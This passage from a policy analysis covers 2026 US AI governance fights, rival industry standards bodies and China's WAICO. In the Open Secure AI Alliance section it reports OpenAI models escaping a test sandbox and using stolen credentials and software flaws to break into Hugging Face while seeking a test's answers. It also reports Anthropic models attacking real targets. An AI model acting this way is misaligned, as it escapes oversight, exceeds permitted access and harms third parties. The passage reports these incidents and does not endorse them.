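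### The calls to the president

In mid-August, officials presented the plan to Trump and briefed several companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump then called Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, which relays reporting by Politico, gives two accounts of the call. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the idea. Someone else briefed on the call said Zuckerberg urged Trump to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach to regulation, but did not ask him to drop the plan.

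Musk and Huang raised objections in separate conversations with Trump. According to The Wall Street Journal's account, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, all three men were concerned about who would be chosen to run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also told Trump that they preferred his current approach. He did not agree to set up the body, which frustrated some of his staff.

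By early September the White House was also considering a weaker alternative, a voluntary scheme modelled on the film industry's age ratings. Constantin (2026) notes in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that neither option would have put the government in charge, so the argument by then was about how much self-regulation to have. Sacks had proposed the ratings model and Musk supported it, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of the Politico story.

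People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the three executives successfully stalled the plan. They may be right, but Trump needed little persuading. His aides had tried for months, without much success, to convince him that AI had serious downsides, and in mid-September he declared that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says instead that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The two accounts are compatible, since officials are unlikely to fight for an order after the president has heard three prominent businessmen criticise it, but the plan might have failed even without the executives' intervention.

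Supporters were lobbying too, and Hassabis had been pitching the plan to White House officials over the summer. The objectors had the advantage of being able to take their case directly to Trump. Some officials told AI companies that they could not build a consensus while chief executives kept going directly to him.

### The White House accord

Zuckerberg then helped produce a substitute. In late September he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, and their conversation led to the idea of an industry pledge, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Administration officials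 also helped shape the text.

Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day, having just ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the six executives who signed with him as Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Huang, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. Each promised that his company would set up four layers of control. The accord initially had no timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the six companies agreed on the dates below at a meeting on 3 December.

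| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
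| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditor, and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord has much less force than the plan it displaced. It carries no penalties. Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common method of testing. Hassabis's plan would eventually have let a single body keep a model off the US market, whereas under the accord only the company can decide to hold its model back.

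Zuckerberg had little to lose by proposing these terms. He had already promised in August that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), and the accord's fourth layer is close to that promise. He told reporters that the accord was a start and not all the industry would ever do, and its text allows that Congress or regulators might later turn the commitments into law.

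Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. The companies therefore look more like abstainers than excluded actors, though they may have had objections they kept private. Their absence could matter later because the signers also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which would make them a small governance body. That body would include Nvidia, which doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which do.

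Other groups may be heard through a separate task force of senior officials, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force is to work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

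### The private Standards Authority

The three laboratories carried on without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Later that month, people familiar with the matter told The Information that the body would probably be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would have no government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

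According to 李's detailed Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's centre already does some of this, but several members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

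The founders had not settled the rules of membership. They expected Meta and many open-weight developers to fall outside the first evaluations, although the Authority could apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks it would write. Some people in the industry worried that the Authority would create a new barrier to entry and give open-weight developers little say in the standards.

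If only the companies under evaluation help write the first standards, Meta could eventually face tests that three competitors designed without it. Latecomers often face this problem, but here the founders would also decide when the latecomer has to comply. Being left out of the evaluations is not itself a harm, and a company that dislikes testing might be relieved.

The lobbying may have produced the arrangement the lobbyists said they feared. Hassabis's plan included federal supervision and places on the board for open-source representatives. After it stalled, the White House told the three laboratories to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved, according to 李. The resulting plan leaves the same three companies in charge, with no federal supervision and no promised places for anyone else. But a private body cannot keep Meta's models off the market,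 so Zuckerberg succeeded if he mainly wanted to avoid compulsory review, though he may have made his position worse if he mainly wanted to stop his competitors from writing the standards.

### Fear of exclusion or dislike of rules

The reported complaint about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is weak evidence of what the three executives wanted. It comes from unnamed people describing private conversations. Executives who wanted to avoid oversight could also have warned about concentrated power because it is a better argument to put to a president. The executives' behaviour before and after the calls is better evidence of their motives.

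In May, Trump was about to sign an executive order under which companies could volunteer their models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg called Trump, and that he postponed the signing while executives were travelling to the ceremony. In June he signed a slimmed-down version with a window of up to 30 days. Under the May draft, national security agencies would have done the testing and no company would have had a seat, so the opposition could not have been about a company being denied one. Sacks reportedly worried that voluntary testing would work like a licence and that a later president could make it compulsory.

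Zuckerberg's public statements suggest the same dislike of outside control. In his August essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, he presented the central question about superintelligence as whether a few institutions would control it or everyone would have access. Griffin and Wagner's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* quotes him calling an "extreme concentration of power" inherently problematic. That fits the complaint he reportedly made to Trump. But Mint reports that he also warned that rules delaying a new model by even a month would put the US lead over China at greater risk. Hassabis had proposed a review of up to 30 days. A seat on the board would have removed that objection only if Meta could have used the seat to shorten the review.

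Meta had belonged to the Frontier Model Forum since 2024 and sat on its board alongside the three laboratories. The Forum cannot delay anyone's release, so Meta's membership suggests that the company is willing to join bodies that do not bind it. Its membership also makes it harder to believe that the three habitually shut Meta out.

"We don't need new laws — we don't need new regulations," Huang said in September, NDTV Profit reported. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a body that could coordinate a slowdown might reduce Nvidia's sales whether or not Huang had a say in it.

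The evidence that fear of exclusion motivated opposition is strongest for Musk. He praised the Hassabis proposal in July and opposed the plan within about two months. He also agreed publicly with Amodei's call in September to slow AI development, so he does not object to every restraint. His company is outside the Frontier Model Forum and would have had reason to worry about who ran a new body. Yet he had lobbied against the May order, and he supported a weaker set of rules in place of the regulator. His praise in July may also have been only politeness about a proposal that was still vague.

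Better evidence would come from situations in which the two motives lead to different behaviour:

| Situation | If the objector fears exclusion | If the objector dislikes rules | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that involve no membership | Accepts them | Opposes them | Zuckerberg and Musk opposed the May order |
| Negotiations over the design | Asks for seats, votes or a fair way of choosing the board | Asks for weaker powers or shorter reviews | Zuckerberg reportedly asked for light-touch appointees |
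| An offer of a real seat under the same rules | Drops the opposition | Keeps opposing | No reported offer |
| A private body that cannot compel anyone | Seeks a seat or attacks the body | Mostly ignores it | Too early to judge |

The request about appointees is hard to classify. It concerns who would sit on the board, which fits a fear of exclusion, but Zuckerberg reportedly asked for people with a particular view of regulation rather than people from Meta. The most useful test would have been for officials to offer Meta a vote on the board while keeping the 30-day review. If Zuckerberg had still objected, membership could not have been the main issue.

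Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel". He accepted that AI needs guardrails and wrote that the dispute was over who writes them and who gets to participate (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Gomez may also want weaker rules, but he has at least publicly taken a position that an offer of a seat could test.

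On this evidence, Zuckerberg and Huang would probably have opposed the regulator even with seats on it, while Musk might not have. A seat would also have had to be unusually valuable to keep any of them quiet. Under the rule that an outsider blocks when c < pL, a company tolerates a fairly large loss if blocking takes a lot of effort. But talking to the president takes almost none, and in Zuckerberg's case Trump placed the call, so even a minor grievance is worth raising. Wider membership is therefore a poor defence against people with this kind of access, unless the body's founders also give them most of what they want.

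### Mistral and the EU AI Act

European companies had used a similar method in 2023, with less success. The European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Act to include binding duties for developers of foundation models, the general models that other companies build products on. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that April, objected. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, an early adviser and shareholder, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022.

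In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators compromised the following month. All developers of general-purpose models would have to meet some documentation and copyright requirements, with partial exemptions for open-weight models. The heavier safety duties would apply only to models that posed a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Mistral's models at the time were well below that level.

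The French government had reasons besides Mistral to resist the rules, and might have done so even if the company had never contacted it. President Macron wanted a French competitor to the American laboratories and had long worried that Europe was regulating technologies it did not produce. Germany also had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha.

The case also has little to do with exclusion. No company votes on EU law, so Mistral was no more excluded than Google or OpenAI, and it had better access than they did to a government with a vote. But France could not stop the law alone. Under EU voting rules, a blocking minority needs at least four states, so even the three governments behind the paper would have needed another. Blocking the law was therefore much harder than blocking was in Washington, where the objectors had to convince one man. This helps to explain why Mistral got a softer law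 rather than no law at all.

Mistral later accepted the softer version, signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. The code sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign even though developers had been able to comment on the drafts, which is another sign that it objects to the rules themselves.

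## Forming a rival industry body

Lobbying can stop a new governance body, but it doesn't give the lobbyist a part in writing the standards that the industry ends up using. A company that wants such a part, and can't get it elsewhere on terms it likes, can found a body of its own. A rival industry body gains influence in four steps, which may overlap:

1. It recruits organisations without seats on the established body, so that its founders can claim to represent the wider industry.
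2. It publishes its own standard, which gives regulators and customers an alternative to the established one.
3. It seeks official recognition. A government might cite the standard in a regulation or accept it when buying products.
4. It offers buyers an alternative label. If customers accept either label, a company can sell to them without satisfying the established body.

A rival body can put pressure on the established one without replacing it. Once customers accept the rival's label, leaving becomes a more attractive option even for the established body's own members, and the established body may have to make concessions to keep them.

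### Competing forest labels

This kind of competition has existed in forestry for about thirty years. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. Environmental groups founded it with some retailers, foresters and indigenous organisations. Independent auditors inspect a forest against the FSC's standard, and if it passes, products made from its wood can carry the FSC label. Forestry companies could join, but the voting system kept them in a minority.

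Many companies instead backed schemes they could control. In the mid-1990s the American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade group, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) and made participation a condition of membership, which made recruitment easy. In Europe, forest owners' associations founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999. It endorses national schemes, later including the SFI, which together cover considerably more forest than the FSC does.

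These companies could have had seats, so they were not strictly excluded. They objected to being outvoted. In Sweden, the federation of small forest owners helped negotiate the FSC's national standard but walked out in 1997 because it disagreed with what the other members wanted, partly over the rights of Sámi herders to graze reindeer on private land. Swedish owners then helped build the European rival, while the country's large forestry companies stayed with the FSC.

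*Governing Through Markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compares companies' support for the FSC in British Columbia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Sweden. Companies were more willing to accept the FSC where they depended on foreign customers under pressure from environmental campaigns, and less willing where a strong association could organise an alternative. Competition led the SFI, which had at first let companies report on themselves, to introduce outside audits and more specific requirements. It also led the FSC to relax some of its rules to attract companies, for example by allowing its label on products that mixed certified wood with other wood.

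*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore, 2020), a later and more detailed comparison, found no such convergence between the FSC's and SFI's rules for American forests. Both had generally become stricter, and the FSC's remained the more prescriptive. The paper distinguished how many issues a standard covers, how much discretion it leaves companies and what level of performance it requires. A standard can cover many more issues at little cost to companies if it requires them to have a policy on each one but doesn't specify what the policy must achieve.

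So the rivalry left companies a less demanding label to choose, but it did not start a race to the bottom. It is hard to say how much of the tightening came from rivalry and how much from pressure by campaigners and buyers. In 2004 the British government assessed the main schemes for its own timber purchases. It accepted the FSC and a Canadian standard as evidence of sustainable forestry, but not the SFI or PEFC. The SFI and PEFC then revised their rules, and the government accepted them the following year. If it had accepted every label from the start, those two schemes would have had much less reason to change.

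### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023, a little over four months after the Frontier Model Forum was founded. Its more than 50 founding members and collaborators included Intel, Sony, the research laboratory CERN, NASA, the Cleveland Clinic and Yale University. Most of them could not have joined the Forum because they do not develop frontier models.

Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, described the alliance as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research lab, complained to him that the past year's conversation about AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". Asked which ones, Gil replied, "You know who." This is the best evidence that a founder of either AI alliance felt left out, but Gil was complaining about attention and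 didn't say that IBM had sought a seat on the Forum or any other body.

The AI Alliance planned to develop benchmarks and evaluation standards, catalogue vetted safety tools, support open models and inform policymakers about "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules aimed at particular uses of AI. It also promised a governing board and a technical oversight committee. The US National Science Foundation agreed to work with it through a pilot programme that gives researchers access to AI resources. This gave the Alliance a link to government, but not official recognition of a standard. Its launch plans also included no label for buyers.

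Some members also had a commercial reason to join. One of the Alliance's aims was to promote software for a wider range of AI chips, and its founding members included AMD, Intel and Cerebras, which all compete with Nvidia. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* listed Nvidia among the absentees. Meta and IBM both released open models, and a seat on the Frontier Model Forum would not have met their need to promote them, because that was not part of the Forum's mission.

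Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, less than six months after launching the Alliance. It might have used the Alliance as leverage to get in, though founding a rival was evidently not necessary for admission, since Amazon joined the same day and had not been part of the Alliance's launch. Meta's decision also suggests that it did not see the two bodies as alternatives. The case that IBM was excluded is a little stronger, because it may not have met the Forum's capability test, but there is no public record that it applied.

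### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The second alliance had a more specific purpose and grew much faster. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* lists all the founding members, who also include IBM, Cisco and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. By 4 August, the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

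The immediate trigger was a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and used stolen credentials and unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) explains that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own computers, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

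NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues from this episode that defenders need capable models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Members have contributed tools for checking an agent's identity, limiting what it can do and finding bugs in code. Bluewin notes that members accept no legally binding obligations by joining. This helps to explain the alliance's rapid growth and makes its membership count a poor measure of commitment.

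The alliance published its first draft guidelines on 4 August, for a scheme it named the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat, among others, wrote the draft and invited public comments. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares the idea to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. SAFE would work roughly as follows:

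- An organisation reports an AI security incident or near miss in confidence. It would have deadlines to meet, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- Reviewers examine the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, the surrounding software and the people operating it.
- SAFE informs others who are affected and looks for failures that keep recurring.
- It publishes recommendations and, where appropriate, tests and configurations that anyone can reuse.

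After an agent reached real systems by mistake, for instance, SAFE might recommend blocking network access by default and stopping the agent automatically whenever its permissions were unclear. The draft proposes independent governance so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the proposed members include customers, independent researchers, governments and standards organisations as well as AI companies. This would be much broader than the Frontier Model Forum's members-only sharing agreement. But SAFE would not assign blame or enforce its recommendations.

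The alliance also has political aims. Nvidia wants policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and opposes blanket restrictions on the most capable ones. At the time, the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, later told an audience in Prague that the company was trying "to get ahead of the conversation" about new laws, Tech.eu reported. John Strand, who owns a security firm, was more sceptical but made a similar point in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, saying that many such initiatives try to set industry standards before governments intervene.

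On 2 September Nvidia handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, had been troubled that one company largely directed an industry consortium, and thought the move would make others more willing to contribute. The founder of a rival body has good reason to give up some control, since companies that resent a few competitors writing the rules are unlikely to want Nvidia to write them instead.

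The Linux Foundation also vets applicants. Weatherford described a queue of "hundreds and hundreds of companies" and said the alliance might not want some companies and organisations. He may have had security risks in mind, which would be reasonable for a group that exchanges information about attacks. Even so, the alliance now has to choose whom to admit, just as the bodies it competes with do, and some of the applicants it turns away may also complain of exclusion.

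### Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not founding members and had not joined by the autumn. The Stack reported that Nvidia had failed to persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to join, which would mean they chose not to. But when someone in Prague asked about OpenAI, Weatherford described the vetting queue without saying whether OpenAI was in it.

The Stack also attributed Anthropic's absence to Dario Amodei's worries about the misuse of open-weight models. His statement for Anthropic explains why he disagreed with an open letter supporting such models, but doesn't mention the alliance. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies had signed the letter three days before the alliance's launch. Amodei agreed with much of it and opposed a ban on open-weight models. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, particularly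 in biology, where a model might help someone make a virus much faster than anyone could produce a vaccine. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. These views would make the alliance's policy aims uncomfortable for Anthropic, so they are plausibly also a reason it stayed out.

It fits the other two companies less well. Google and OpenAI both signed the letter, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Meta, which co-founded the AI Alliance, also signed but has not joined Nvidia's group either. Nobody has publicly explained these absences. Bluewin suggests a financial motive, since companies that sell access to closed models could gain from restrictions on open ones. That is a reason to avoid Nvidia's group, but it doesn't explain why Google and OpenAI signed the letter.

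The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic weakens SAFE in particular. OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Unless both companies report to SAFE, it will miss the kind of incident that prompted its creation.

### Whether exclusion explains Nvidia's alliance

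Nvidia does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but it has cooperated with the leading laboratories through other groups. In 2024 it was a founding sponsor of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group on AI security. AI News' *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS* lists the other sponsors. In June 2026, a month before launching its alliance, Nvidia helped found Akrites, which coordinates repairs to important open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the other founders. The table shows how far the memberships overlap.

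| Company | Frontier Model Forum | AI Alliance at launch | Coalition for Secure AI at launch | Akrites at launch | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| IBM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
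| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Microsoft and Amazon both have seats on the Forum and still joined Nvidia's alliance, Microsoft as a founding member and Amazon on 4 August, so lack of a seat cannot have been their reason. The alliance also cannot have been a response to the Standards Authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, because news of that plan emerged only in September. Demis Hassabis's proposal for a US standards body, published 13 days before the alliance's launch, might have worried Nvidia, but it included open-source representatives on the board.

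Nvidia had a sufficient commercial reason to want a coalition to defend open models. Axios observes that the company benefits from every new model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to models that only they control. Restrictions on open models would hurt Nvidia, so it would probably have wanted such a coalition even as a member of the Forum.

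The break-in at Hugging Face gave the coalition its best argument and may have influenced when it launched. But the coalition launched with 36 partners only six days after OpenAI's disclosure, so Nvidia may have started recruiting earlier. The Stack instead links the alliance to the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best closed models. That release made restrictions on open models more likely, which gave Nvidia another reason to organise.

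Exclusion may explain why some smaller companies joined the alliance, but not why Nvidia founded it. By October the members included the model developers Mistral, Cohere, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, none of which has a seat on the Forum. Cohere's chief executive had complained in September about who gets to write the rules, and the alliance offers a company like that an easy way to help draft a standard. If the Forum had a broader membership, fewer companies might therefore have joined the alliance, but Nvidia would still have had a reason to form it.

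### What rivalry could do to AI standards

Neither AI alliance has gone as far as the forestry schemes. Both recruited widely, and Nvidia's has published a draft, but neither launched with a label that a hospital or bank could look for when buying an AI system. Their work also overlaps only partly with the Forum's, which concentrates on the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models. The clearest overlap is incident reporting, for which the planned Standards Authority also intends to write rules. A company could then choose between two industry schemes, or have to report the same incident twice.

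Forestry gives some reason to hope that such competition would make both schemes stricter. If SAFE publishes useful findings for everyone, the Forum may find it harder to justify sharing similar information only among six companies. The Forum already plans to pilot sharing with non-members, so wider sharing alone would not prove that competition had worked. A sudden expansion of sharing soon after SAFE began operating would be better evidence.

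But most of the conditions that helped in forestry are missing in AI. The FSC gave environmental groups real power and had a demanding standard that campaigners could use to judge its competitors. Companies dominate both the established Forum and the AI alliances that might compete with it. Two industry bodies could compete for members by asking less of them, and customers would have no strict standard to judge them by.

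Buyers also have less reason to demand strict standards for some of the most serious risks. A bank will want evidence that an AI agent cannot leak its data, so competition could well improve standards for data security. The bank has much less direct interest in whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Timber buyers did not suffer directly from bad forestry either, but campaigners and governments made some of them care. A government could have a similar effect if it set a minimum standard for the AI it buys and rejected labels that fell short. If it accepted any industry label, companies would have good reason to choose the cheapest.

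## Founding a rival organisation of states

Governments can found rival bodies too, and a treaty can give such a body legal standing and a budget. The main example in AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, which Chinese officials present as an answer to developing countries' exclusion from AI governance. Governments have founded similar rivals in banking and energy, and scholars have studied why.

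### From choosing a forum to founding one

When several institutions deal with the same subject, a government can choose the one most likely to give it the result it wants. Scholars call this forum shopping. Canada, for example, challenged US duties on its softwood lumber both at the World Trade Organization and under the North American Free Trade Agreement.

The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane examined a more ambitious strategy in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), in which states use one institution to challenge another. They apply the term in their title when three conditions hold:

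1. An institution with its own mission and rules already exists in the field.
2. A coalition that is dissatisfied with it moves its activity to a different institution.
3. The second institution's rules or practices conflict with those of the first, or change them significantly.

A coalition's dissatisfaction with an institution usually has an outside cause, such as a change in a government's power or priorities. The coalition can then argue for reform and threaten to leave. If the other members refuse, the coalition can take the matter to a friendlier institution that already exists, which Morse and Keohane call regime shifting, or found a new one, which they call competitive regime creation. They expect some institutions to gain from the contest and others to lose authority or status. They describe such contests but do not claim to predict when one will happen.

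None of the three conditions requires a state to have been excluded. A full member can be dissatisfied enough to found a rival organisation, and a state without a seat may not care.

### Evidence from development banks and renewable energy

The best-known precedent is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed in October 2013. Three years earlier, the governors of the International Monetary Fund had approved a reform that would raise China's share of the votes from about 4% to about 6%. The reform needed the consent of members holding 85% of the votes, so the United States could block it alone. Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016, the month the new bank opened in Beijing. China holds about 26% of the votes in the bank, enough to block major decisions.

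The delay probably strengthened China's case for a new bank, but it is doubtful that prompt reform would have prevented one. A 6% share of the IMF's votes would have given China much less power than a veto in its own institution. The IMF also lends to governments in financial crises, while the new bank pays for roads, power stations and similar projects. China had large reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad.

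Tyler Pratt tested the more general argument in *Angling for Influence* (2021), a study of development banks founded since 1944. He argues that states expect their votes to reflect their power, and those with too few ask for more. Negotiations over votes often fail because each side is unsure what the other would accept and whether it would keep its promises. The under-represented states then set up a bank they can control.

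Pratt found that new banks were more likely when votes in the existing ones did not match states' power. A simple comparison could mislead, because a state that plans to leave might stop trying to gain votes in the old bank. Pratt therefore used the original distribution of World Bank votes, which governments settled at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944. That distribution affected how well represented states were for decades, but it could not have been a response to plans made much later.

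This is good evidence that having too few votes can lead states to found rival organisations. But the states Pratt studied were typically members already, so it is weaker evidence about states with no seat. His argument also concerns states strong enough to build an alternative, and few of the countries left out of AI governance are that strong.

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) also began with dissatisfied members of an existing organisation. Germany led its creation, with support from Denmark and Spain, and 75 states signed its founding treaty in Bonn in January 2009. All three countries belonged to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which rich oil-importing countries had set up in the 1970s. In *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance* (2013), a case study of IRENA's creation, Thijs Van de Graaf found that the three governments considered the IEA captured by fossil-fuel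 and nuclear interests and saw little prospect of changing it from within.

The older International Energy Agency admitted only OECD members, which ruled out nearly all developing countries. That exclusion made it easier for Germany to recruit members for IRENA, but it was not why Germany wanted the new agency. Exclusion may also have made it easier to recruit members for Nvidia's security alliance, without being the reason for founding it.

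Neither the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank nor the International Renewable Energy Agency replaced the institution it challenged. The bank financed many of its early projects jointly with the World Bank, and the agency later shared a database of renewable-energy policies with the International Energy Agency. Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined the bank as founding members, although the United States had urged its allies to stay out.

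### How the World AI Cooperation Organization works

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. By June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up preparations and inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

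China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and representatives of 28 other states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). The next day he told the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, and 38 had signed by November.

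Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. It covers only civilian AI. The organisation's purposes are to widen access to the technology, expand cooperation, create fair conditions for development and deal with risks together. Its functions include:

- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it
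- training people and building up members' technical capacity
- aligning national strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- supporting open-source development
- promoting global governance in step with the work of the UN.

None of these functions includes testing models before release or penalising developers, so a state can join without giving the organisation much control over its companies.

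Any state may apply to join. The agreement sets no political or technical conditions, but the Council must approve each application. The Council, made up of the member states, makes the decisions with support from a Secretariat. Its quorum is two-thirds of the members. Members try to reach consensus, and if they cannot, a proposal passes with two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and if all 20 voted, a proposal would need 14 votes. With 38 members, the figures would be 26 and 18.

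China has no veto under these rules, which makes the organisation formally more equal than the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China is more likely to exert influence through money, technology and the headquarters in Shanghai.

Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes of contributor and another for the least developed countries. The Council can also take a member's level of development into account. The organisation may accept money from companies, individuals, international organisations and other governments, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. Chinese AI companies could therefore become important funders if the other members agree.

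The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras worries that the organisation could start with so few members that it would amount to a bilateral arrangement. With three members, two would make a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (decision published by Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first state to ratify and that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries (Xinhua, in Chinese, 9 November 2026). Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, Tatar-inform reported. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but a Russian government decree took effect that day, and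 the site may have mistaken the decree's date for the agreement's.

Members first met in Beijing in November. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some other members liked the idea. Another called for fair and affordable access to AI models and computing power, and complained about technological restrictions, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. There is little other work to judge so far.

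### An unoccupied position among fifteen instruments

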